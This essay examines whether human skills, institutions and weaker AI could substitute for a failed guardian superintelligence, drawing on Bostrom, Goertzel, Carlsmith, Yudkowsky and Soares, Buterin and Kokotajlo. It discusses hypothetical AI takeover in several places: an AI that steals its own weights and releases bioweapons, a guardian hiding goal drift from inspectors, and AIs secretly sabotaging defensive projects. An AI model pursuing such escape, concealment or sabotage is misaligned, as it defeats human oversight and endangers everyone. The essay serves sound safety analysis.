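# Whether independent human capacity could substitute for a failed superintelligent defender

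## What a superintelligent defender would do, and how it could fail

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters) whose ongoing task is to protect humanity from existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The threats include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroids and hostile AIs. Supporters want one system to foresee such dangers, prepare defences, watch the whole world for warning signs and step in before a catastrophe begins. People who relied on such a system would need to know what they could still do for themselves if it failed.

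Nobody has built a superintelligence of any kind, so claims about how a guardian AI would behave or fail are about a hypothetical design. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that matches feared failures of superintelligence to historical harms, says in its opening line that no superintelligence exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom still asks when to develop one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities no AI has yet shown.

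### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Much of the reasoning behind the proposal goes back to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom credits luck, more than care, for the absence of a black ball so far.

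His example is "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But if physics had turned out differently, anyone might have been able to set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because physics students would rediscover the method, and confiscation would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Many cities would be destroyed, and even after a collapse, the next society that learned to make glass and generators could discover the method again.

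From this Bostrom builds a precise claim. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That is well short of extinction. The default condition has three features:

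- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be over eight thousand people in a population of eight billion. Nobody knows in advance whether a given black ball would need one willing user or a hundred thousand to bring civilization down. If every order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, halving the residual rules out only 6 per cent of the cases, because a halving covers 0.3 of the five orders of magnitude. Bostrom's own estimate is that it would reduce the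 risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

Other remedies are also incomplete. Censorship does not prevent rediscovery, and restricting materials does not help when they are already in every kitchen. He argues that this leaves only extremely effective preventive policing combined with strong global governance. Both would have to be in place beforehand, since a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react and a surveillance system takes years to build. As an illustration, he describes a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around their neck. Software would flag suspicious activity, and human officers would decide how to respond. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

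Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to deny it confidently. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questions whether technology is pushing the world towards easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. The tags in Bostrom's illustration require officers and pattern-recognition software but no superintelligence, so a reader could accept the whole hypothesis and still want a human institution in charge.

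### Why hand the job to a machine

The guardian AI proposal therefore also depends on the premise that no human organisation could do the guarding well enough. The argument is that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so trial and error is useless and someone must remove every threat in advance. That requires forecasting technologies that do not yet exist, finishing defences before the matching weapons, watching the whole planet without a break, and having enough power to stop anyone anywhere. Human organisations are slow and biased, and cannot follow the world's data in real time. AI seems likely to mature before nanotechnology or advanced biotechnology, so a guardian might be ready before the dangers it would have to meet.

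The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers and the way it lowers barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control. He thinks that work on making AI do what its developers intend does not remove this danger, and that it speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He does not propose a guardian, but if he is right, an obedient superintelligence would protect the world only if someone gave it that job.

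The argument is weakest in requiring a defence to remove every threat in advance. Humans certainly cannot do that, but nobody has shown that a guardian could either, and a defence that stops nine threats in ten is still worth having. In its most ambitious form, the proposal also has the guardian keep every other mind, human or artificial, below a fixed level of intelligence so that nothing can ever rival it. That would rule out the strongest kinds of backup by design.

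The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had sketched a more modest version years earlier. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a massive force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, help to abolish disease and scarcity, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The purpose was to buy time while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. (His later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold such AI back forever.)

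Goertzel rests the case for an AI nanny on five premises. First, nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, smaller and less capable groups can do greater damage. Third, humans become less able to monitor technology as it advances. Fourth, a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good outcome at full power. Fifth, very long-term limits on new technology are undesirable. He calls the first four likely but uncertain, and the fifth a value judgement.

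The claim that a nanny would be easier to build is the most open to challenge. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) relay Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. Turchin and his co-authors also warn that a country that set out to build an AI to suppress all others might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They describe weaker nannies, down to a surveillance network with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improving AI. These would be easier to control but would protect against fewer threats.

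Goertzel considered the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the nanny started work, when nobody could undo the mistake. His entire reply was "Oops." The nanny's strong inhibition against changing its goals would protect it from corruption, but would also keep people from correcting it. Goertzel added a goal of staying open to the possibility that the nanny had misread its instructions, but conceded that it might misread that goal too.

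### Hostile failure, outage and slow failure

Bostrom warned that a powerful world government would create a "single point of failure". The phrase applies at least as well to a guardian AI. What people could do after a guardian AI failed would depend heavily on how it failed.

In a hostile failure, the guardian AI acts against humanity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a fictional case in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour in a system with no malice. A guardian ordered to minimise the chance of catastrophe might, for example, identify human laboratories as the most likely source of one and start destroying them and killing their staff. It would have every advantage its builders had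 given it, and some people conclude that only another superintelligence could stop it.

If people seized the guardian AI, everyone else would be in much the same position as if the AI itself had turned hostile, because they would face the same surveillance and robots. Bostrom suggests that a pernicious ideology or special interest might permanently capture a world government, and Goertzel's critics asked whether the builders of an AI nanny would secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel answered that rivals would have reason to capture and torture anyone they suspected of this, and that an open, international project would make it less likely. Human captors differ from a hostile AI in some ways that could matter, since they quarrel, grow old and probably want to go on living among other people.

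In an outage, the guardian AI stops protecting people but does not attack them. Someone may have destroyed it, switched it off or withdrawn it, or it may have broken down. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different dangers dominate at different stages of AI development, and a sudden halt belongs to the late stages, when much else depends on the system. If a guardian rewrites part of its own code, restarts and never comes back, it stops watching for pathogens and asteroids. It also stops running everything else it controlled, which might include power grids and hospitals, and robots it used to direct might carry on without direction. People then face the ordinary natural and human dangers, plus the disruption caused by the stoppage.

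In a slow failure, the guardian's protection or its goals get worse over years, perhaps without anyone noticing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which strike suddenly, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions pile up. Protection might decay if a guardian screens every order for synthetic DNA but its knowledge of which sequences are dangerous gradually falls out of date. It could go on reporting a perfect record to inspectors who no longer know how to check it. If its goals decayed, the guardian might forbid one risky line of research, then a neighbouring one, then the journals and meetings where people could object, until nobody had a practical way to reverse its decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki call the end of such a path permanent disempowerment, and note that people might remain alive and even prosperous throughout.

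One kind of failure can lead to another. A defender whose goals gradually go wrong may become openly hostile, and people who managed to destroy a hostile defender would immediately face an outage, since the defender would be gone.

### What "substitute" could mean

Human fallback capacity is the set of skills, equipment, institutions and weaker AI systems that work without the guardian AI and are under human control. A vaccine factory that only the guardian can operate does not count, however many people it employs, and neither does an AI that works without the guardian but is not under human control.

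Whether independent human capacity could substitute for the guardian depends on what people expect of it. The most demanding standard is that humans do the guardian's whole job, indefinitely and equally well. Anyone who accepts the case for building a guardian has already denied that this is possible, since human inability was the reason for building it. A less demanding standard is that people hold out until someone repairs or replaces the guardian. The length of the gap then matters as much as the quality of the defence, and this standard assumes that a repaired guardian would be worth having back. The least demanding standard is that enough people survive the failure, with enough knowledge and equipment to rebuild. Turchin and colleagues describe an outcome of this kind, in which a group of "AI survivors" outlasts an AI that halts or leaves Earth, and the survivors may restore civilization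 to some extent. They still class this outcome as unacceptable because of the suffering and the remaining risk of extinction.

A person can consistently believe that humans could not do a failed defender's whole job, could hold out through a short outage, and might survive after a hostile failure. Disputes about human backup make no progress when one side is asking about doing the whole job and the other about surviving a hostile failure.

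### Prevention, response and resilience

The tool for comparing these efforts comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They divide defence into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. For an engineered virus, vetting laboratory staff belongs to prevention, early detection and quarantine to response, and a self-sufficient refuge to resilience. A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is a product:

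P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global) × P(kills everyone)

P(becomes global) is the chance that the catastrophe spreads worldwide, given that it has started. P(kills everyone) is the chance that, given that it has spread worldwide, nobody survives or the survivors never recover and eventually die out.

If a hypothetical threat has a 10 per cent chance of starting this century, a 20 per cent chance of then becoming global, and a 5 per cent chance of then killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of these factors halves the total to one in two thousand. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects, since taking five points off the first factor halves the total, while taking five points off the second reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which factor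 they can halve the most times for the money, and that a large enough budget should usually be spread across all three factors, because the cheap improvements to any one of them run out.

This is moderately good news for human fallback capacity. People who could do nothing to prevent a threat might still greatly reduce the risk of extinction by containing it or outliving it. How much they reduce it depends on how the defender fails. After an outage, a remote refuge faces a virus that cannot seek it out. In a hostile failure, it faces what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an agency risk, an opponent that deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate their plans for survival. The same refuge may then do far less to lower the last factor.

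The formula measures only extinction, so a guardian that kept every human alive but permanently powerless would score as zero risk. The analysis also leaves out interactions between the layers, although the paper does advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards. A guardian AI that ran prevention, response and resilience together would create this risk, because one fault in it could raise all three factors at once.

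## The case that human backup is useless against a superintelligence

The bleakest view of human backup assumes that the defender fails by turning hostile. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated its central claim as the hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI agent can stop a superintelligent AI agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An agent here is an AI that makes plans and carries them out, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. If the hypothesis is true, people facing a hostile defender might delay its victory but could not prevent it, whatever skills, equipment and weaker AI they had kept in reserve.

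The argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would have ways of taking control that people could not have thought of, and so could not have blocked in advance.
2. People would also fail to recognise some of these plans until it was too late to react.
3. At least one of the plans would succeed against every defence that people could build without knowing what was coming.
4. Nothing under human control, including weaker AI, could supply the ability that people lack.

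If all four claims are true, human fallback capacity could not defeat a hostile guardian. The claims about foresight and detection are fairly easy to believe, but it is much harder to show that an unforeseen plan would beat every general defence.

### Plans that people could not foresee or detect

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, calls a strategy superhuman if humans could not have come up with it, or could not recognise it as a bid for power while it was under way. A strategy can meet one condition without the other. If a guardian found a way to make a weapon using chemistry that nobody had studied, people would have had no reason to restrict the ingredients, but inspectors might still notice a strange factory going up and stop the work. Conversely, a careful briber might leave no trace, but everyone knows that an attacker could bribe a laboratory technician,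 so a laboratory can require two people to open the freezer.

The serious threat is a plan that people could neither foresee nor detect, because rules made in advance would not cover it and monitoring would not catch it. Carlsmith finds it extremely plausible that such plans exist. Such a plan would defeat prevention and most of response, since people cannot contain something they have not recognised. Resilience depends less on foresight, because people can build a refuge with its own food and air without knowing how a catastrophe will begin. To show that resilience would also fail, the sceptic has to argue that a hostile guardian would find and destroy every refuge.

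There may be too many possible plans for people to block, even if they could have thought of each one. Carlsmith credits Owen Cotton-Barratt, first author of the paper on defence in depth, with an example in which one robber tries to steal a painting from a museum and an equally skilled robber guards it. The guard can imagine any particular theft as well as the thief can. But there may be a vast number of ways to take the painting, and most of them look innocent until the last moment. The thief needs only one of them to work, so the guard loses despite being just as intelligent.

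Speed makes detection harder. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, relays their point that the switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a human. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would fit nearly three years of thinking into the day a committee spends deciding whether an alarm is real. Its factories and shipments would not speed up in proportion, so the advantage is greatest for attacks that need little physical work.

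### An attack nobody can predict

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligence would win even though nobody can say how. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains this with Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. A spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict that it will beat a human. Its moves are hard to predict because it plays better than people do, since anyone who could always predict them could play equally well.

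Yudkowsky and Soares call the overall outcome an "easy call" and the details "hard calls". Defenders who know only that they will probably lose cannot decide whether to stockpile masks, guard power stations or disconnect computers.

Some of the attack might use technology that does not exist yet. Kraus quotes the book's comparison of the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. Training could not have prepared the regiment for aircraft. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions, but would not have been completely helpless, since people have predicted many inventions decades or centuries ahead. Defenders might therefore foresee some kinds of weapons without knowing how to make them.

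Both comparisons leave a gap in the argument. People are confident in Stockfish because it has a long record of wins, in a game with fixed rules where both sides start with the same pieces. No such record exists for a superintelligence fighting humanity. The result also depends on resources as well as skill, and a strong engine that starts without its queen can lose to a much weaker player. The cavalry example is mostly about resources, because modern soldiers are not noticeably cleverer than soldiers in 1825. They win because two centuries of industry gave them better weapons before the battle began. The comparison fits only if a superintelligence could get its new weapons built before people stopped it.

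By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to run advanced simulations, extract all the information it can from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. He also objects more generally that intelligence is not the same as power.

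One version of the sceptics' case does not depend on disputed claims about future inventions. In the book's fictional story, according to AI Frontiers, even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete humanity. It could copy itself almost at once, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood, and the copies would share one goal and work around the clock. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, likewise argues that AIs without godlike abilities could kill, enslave or confine everyone if aimed at that goal. This version makes the danger easier to believe, but it also weakens the claim that only a superintelligence could resist a superintelligence. If numbers and speed can make up for a lack of brilliance, they might do so for the defenders as well.

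Yudkowsky also doubts that people would prepare even where they could. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has argued that defensive technology could hold off a hostile AI. Commenting on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* before he had read Buterin's argument, Yudkowsky asked people with similar hopes why nobody had built an AI to talk users out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to a shutdown of gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. These examples are a good reason to expect people to neglect their defences, but human backup would be useless in principle only if those defences would fail even when built.

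### Whether only another superintelligent agent would do

In 2024, Carlsmith called his hypothesis worryingly plausible but not fully obvious. He makes a weaker claim in his newer essays. He expects that reliably blocking a superintelligence's plans would take superhuman-quality thinking, both to anticipate the plans and to recognise them in progress. Many weaker or more specialised AI systems, perhaps with human help, might together supply that thinking in place of another superintelligent agent.

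Human backup fails by definition under the 2024 hypothesis because it includes no superintelligent agent. Under the newer claim, a large collection of weaker AIs under human control might be enough, but humans without AI would still lose.

In another essay of the series, Carlsmith asks whether the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage. He finds this "disturbingly plausible" if AI abilities rise very fast, but far from obvious. Somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and would have spent time strengthening defences, and rival developers would have powerful systems of their own. He says it is unclear how much advantage real superintelligence gives over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. He also lists sources of resistance that involve no rival agent:

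- AI systems that do not pursue long-term goals, which might handle tasks such as finding flaws in code
- tools whose workings humans can check for themselves
- the infrastructure and power that humans already hold
- situations in which defence is so much easier than attack that weaker minds can hold off stronger ones

If the original hypothesis is right, the obvious backup for a guardian is a second guardian. But Carlsmith points out that superintelligent agents strong enough to restrain one another could also cooperate to take over. They would not need to share goals, as long as each expected to gain from the deal. They might also turn on humans separately, without any deal. Copies of one AI would make especially poor backups, because a flaw that made one hostile would probably be present in the others (a common-cause failure). Carlsmith expects some correlation even between AIs from different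 companies, since developers use similar training methods.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AIs would in many scenarios fail to stop out-of-control ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remedies he considers feasible are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating out-of-control AIs, or relying on friendly ones that humans could not correct.

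If Byrnes is right, beating a superintelligence could require a superintelligent ally, and even that might not be enough. Sceptics who dismiss human backup because it cannot guarantee victory would then have to dismiss a second guardian for the same reason.

### What a former guardian would start with

Most discussions of hostile superintelligence imagine an AI that begins with very little and has to gain power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, secretly steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), runs an unmonitored copy of itself and gains access to biological laboratories. It starts a pandemic and improves itself into a true superintelligence only after these steps. Kraus treats the steps as chances for people to stop it. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make it harder for Sable to steal its weights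 and start a pandemic.

This reply works well for Sable but much less well for a former guardian AI, which would already have most of what Sable needed on the day it turned hostile. It would not have to break in anywhere, because it would be running on computers around the world with its builders' permission and would have access to laboratories as part of its job inspecting them. It would also command whatever robots or police it had used to stop other threats.

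The guardian would also have people's trust. If a guardian with a good record ordered a laboratory evacuated or an airport closed, most people would assume that it had found a danger and was dealing with it. An inspector who would stop an unexplained shipment from a stranger might let the same shipment through if it came from the guardian. Unlike Sable, which had to hide its identity, a guardian could give its orders openly and hide only the reason for them.

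The guardian's control of the defences might be its greatest advantage. It would run the alarm for new pathogens and keep the list of emergency food stores. People would probably have come to depend on vaccines, detectors and encryption that it had designed, and nobody could completely check a superhuman design. A guardian planning to turn hostile could build weaknesses into these designs or withhold its best ideas for defence.

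*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Marine Corps University, describes a fictional American AI that urges the country's leaders to give it unrestricted access to all defence systems. It insists that only AI control can stop attacks by a Chinese rival, and on 27 May 2030 it takes total control of national security. The case for a guardian AI is similar, because anyone who believes humans cannot do the job also has a reason to give the AI whatever it asks for.

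A guardian would weaken several of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt. If its job included preventing hostile AI, it might have suppressed the rival systems that could have restrained it. People might have retired their weaker AIs and handed over much of their infrastructure to the guardian. Tools that humans can check and situations that strongly favour defence would still help, but only if people had kept the relevant equipment out of the guardian's control.

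These advantages come from the guardian's design and role, not from superintelligence alone. Its builders could refuse it control of laboratories, or keep food stores and a radio network that it could not reach. But each refusal would limit its ability to protect people. A guardian that cannot enter a laboratory, for example, cannot stop an attack that someone is preparing inside it. Carlsmith makes a related point about AI in general, which is that people could try to keep a superintelligence locked up if they had no use for it, but using it means giving it some ability to affect the world. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest when the guardian has enough power to stop anyone anywhere.

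### From a hostile guardian to every other threat

Sceptics can try to extend the argument to threats other than the guardian itself. People would have built the guardian because they could not handle engineered pandemics, new weapons and other dangers themselves. If it failed, they would still be unable to handle them, so human backup would be useless against those dangers too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lends this some support, arguing that AI-driven progress will force the world to deal with major challenges far faster than human institutions can manage, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

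Carlsmith's hypothesis concerns an opponent that thinks, so it does not extend to threats such as asteroids and viruses. Unforeseeable and undetectable plans are dangerous because a superior mind studies the defences and looks for a gap. An asteroid cannot do this, and a virus, though it spreads and mutates, cannot read a quarantine plan and work out a way around it.

The extension also rests on the mistaken assumption that defences worse than a guardian's are useless. Suppose that, with no defence, a catastrophic pandemic had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. A guardian cuts this to 1 in 10,000 but then fails, and people working without it can only cut the risk to 1 in 300. The annual risk is now more than 30 times what it was under the guardian, but still a third of what it would be with no defence. These numbers are invented to illustrate that human defences could be far too weak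 to replace a guardian and still prevent most of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

A threat that only a superintelligence could create does not necessarily need a superintelligence to counter it. Highly skilled engineers built Germany's radar in the Second World War, but British bombers confused it in July 1943 by dropping strips of foil-covered paper. Many inventions have no such cheap countermeasure. Whether engineered pathogens have one depends on how they spread, which nobody can determine by comparing the attacker's intelligence with the defender's.

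The extension holds in some cases. If the guardian had been holding back a hostile superintelligence, its failure would leave humans facing the kind of opponent that Carlsmith's hypothesis describes. A physical threat might also have no remedy that human research could find. But someone has to show this for each threat, because saying that a danger "needs a superintelligence" assumes that humans could not handle it, which is the point in dispute.

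Whether Forethought's concern about speed applies also depends on how the guardian fails. If the guardian were the only superintelligence and it stopped, new inventions would probably come more slowly. Dangerous technologies that already existed would remain, just as nobody can put back the balls in Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn.

### What the argument proves, and what it leaves untouched

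If all four premises are true, people could not take back control from a guardian that kept its abilities and was determined to remove humans, nor could they hold out against it indefinitely. They would have to deal with the risk of hostile failure before giving the guardian its powers, because preparations for resisting it afterward would not let them win.

Calling such preparations useless requires near certainty about the outcome, which Yudkowsky has. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. For that to happen, someone must build the AI, it must turn out badly, and it must win, so Yudkowsky must be at least that confident that such an AI would win. The book's website is milder in places. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement to a chapter titled "We'd Lose", calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent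 AIs "a dicey affair".

A less certain reader might give each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the premises were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, leaving roughly a one in three chance that the argument fails. The sceptic can reasonably reply that the premises are linked, since an AI clever enough to make one true would probably make the others true as well. Even so, a one in ten chance that human defences would matter could justify spending a lot of money on them when the alternative is extinction.

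Defences that would probably lose a fight might also help to prevent one. Carlsmith compares an AI's decision to that of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but has about an even chance of failing or getting caught. Like her, an AI facing real resistance has to weigh the consequences of failure, which an AI that is almost sure to win can ignore. This effect depends on the AI having something to lose, so a guardian that expected people to shut it down anyway might attack despite poor odds.

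Losing control is also different from extinction. AI Frontiers relays Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with orangutans, whose forests humans destroy for the land, without ill will. Orangutans have lost any say over their future, but some are still alive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse for humans, and in their story the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The conclusion that nobody would survive depends on this claim about how a superintelligence would use the planet, as well as on the claim that people would lose every contest with it.

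The argument does not apply to an outage, because there is no opponent. The Marine Corps University story ends with an outage: the American and Chinese AIs destroy each other, and the humans, whom neither could directly harm, lose the advanced technology they had come to rely on. Accepting every premise about superhuman strategy would not tell us whether those people could restart a waterworks or grow enough food. Nor would it tell us whether people could cope with a volcanic eruption or another natural hazard while no AI defender was working.

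The argument applies only partly to slow failure. While a guardian's protection is only decaying, it has no hostile plan to hide, and people need only notice the decline. But if its goals are also drifting, it may come to treat correction as a threat and start hiding the change. The premises about undetectable plans would then increasingly apply, and people who had waited for clear proof might be too late to act.

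## The case that preparation and physical limits keep human defence possible

Some people who accept that a superintelligence would outthink humanity still doubt that it would be sure to win. Vitalik Buterin argues that people could prepare defences that might stop it from winning. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, argue that some barriers would hold however clever the attacker was, because they depend on mathematics and physics. Both arguments mainly concern hostile failure.

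### Defences that improve along with the threat

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin replies to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

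Buterin objects that only one side in this scenario makes any progress. It has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people have no better protection against infection than today. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters. He thinks such measures, combined with rapid testing and better ways to prime the immune system, could stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. He admits that this does not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, which includes hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that most immune systems might fail to recognise. But he doubts that either would give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

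Buterin therefore describes how easily the leading AI could eliminate everyone else as "a knob whose position is very much up for debate". Governments can make it harder by slowing the most dangerous development, spreading AI capabilities more widely and paying for defences. Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says they grow stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

He also names three conditions that would have to hold for the defences to protect more than a few enthusiasts:

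- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the hostile AI does not control them all.
- The hostile AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The hostile AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

Buterin thinks governments might keep local control by choosing locally developed and open-source systems, or might all depend on one supplier. He is more hopeful about defending against hacking than most security experts are. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do great damage for a while, but once developers had such tools too, they could find the flaws before releasing their code. Some bugs would remain in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but he expects neither exception to apply to the systems that keep people alive. If millions of superintelligent programmers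 could not secure even those systems, he says, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as it is in the scenario.

The damaging phase that Buterin expects has arguably begun. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it was pointed at, and that people are struggling to check and repair everything such models find. Buterin may still be right about how the contest ends, but a defence that takes ten years to become sound does not help against an attack that comes two years from now.

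To counter persuasion, he proposes a less uniform information environment and AI that is loyal to the person using it. He argues that if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to protect only the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions.

A guardian AI in its most ambitious form would break all three of Buterin's conditions from the start, because it would have robots, access to computers and the public's trust. Buterin warns against this arrangement, arguing that building one dominant AI and hoping it stays well-behaved could make people less safe, because it removes their means of responding if the AI misbehaves. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central system of surveillance and force and use it to attack.

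Kokotajlo shares the worry about a single dominant AI but thinks it is sometimes impractical to protect every potential victim. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because putting everyone in body armour is not feasible. He concludes that at least the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy. The two positions are partly compatible, since a society can have both a trustworthy guardian AI and defences of its own. They conflict if the guardian insists on being able to bypass those defences, as one with worldwide responsibilities might.

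### Why a partly failed attack might be enough to deter one

Buterin argues that human defence needs only a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail, though he does not expect people to win a biological war against a superintelligence. An AI that already holds a powerful position would then have a strong reason not to try, like the tempted employee in Carlsmith's comparison. The biosecurity specialist Andrew Snyder-Beattie makes the same point about biological weapons.

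A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose an AI values its present position at S, complete victory at W and a failed attack at F. If p is its chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > S, which means p > (S − F) / (W − F)

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values victory at 100, its present position at 90 and failure at zero. Attacking makes sense for it only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it valued its present position at only 20, it would attack at any chance above 20 per cent. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that is already satisfied with its position, as a guardian with a secure role might well be.

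The value of F matters just as much. In the *AI 2027* story, the survivors in bunkers and submarines do almost no harm to Consensus-1, because it has drones to kill them. If such a failure left the AI with 80 of its 90 points, a 50 per cent chance of success would be enough to make an attack worthwhile. So the survivors would need some way to harm the AI or deny it something it wanted, such as by cutting power to its computers. These defences would deter the AI only if it knew about them, but the more it knew, the better it could plan around them. A patient AI might also wait and work quietly on raising p.

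### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin is that nobody independent would be left to build the defences. He imagines that by 2028 the leading AI companies have absorbed, joined or crushed their competitors. The AIs designing vaccines and filters would then be the same misaligned AIs (ones whose goals are not what their makers intended) that were planning the attack, or systems derived from them. Kokotajlo suggests that the leading company and its AI could fund an impressive range of defensive projects while omitting, or doing badly, the few that would stop a takeover.

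The sabotage could also be hidden in a product that otherwise works. One reader of the exchange imagined an AI that invents an unusual virus and then sells filters that stop every virus except that one. A laboratory testing the filters against known viruses would find nothing wrong.

The researcher Tom Davidson answered that people might be able to detect an AI's neglect of defensive work. Employees who did not want to die could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Davidson doubted that a company would do this, and was unsure how much it would help.

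His test could catch an AI that left out an idea people could think of themselves. It would not reveal ideas that only the AI could have had, or a hidden flaw in a project on both lists. But people already know how to make many of the defences Buterin wants, such as filters and lamps, so an AI would find it hard to leave these off its list without looking odd.

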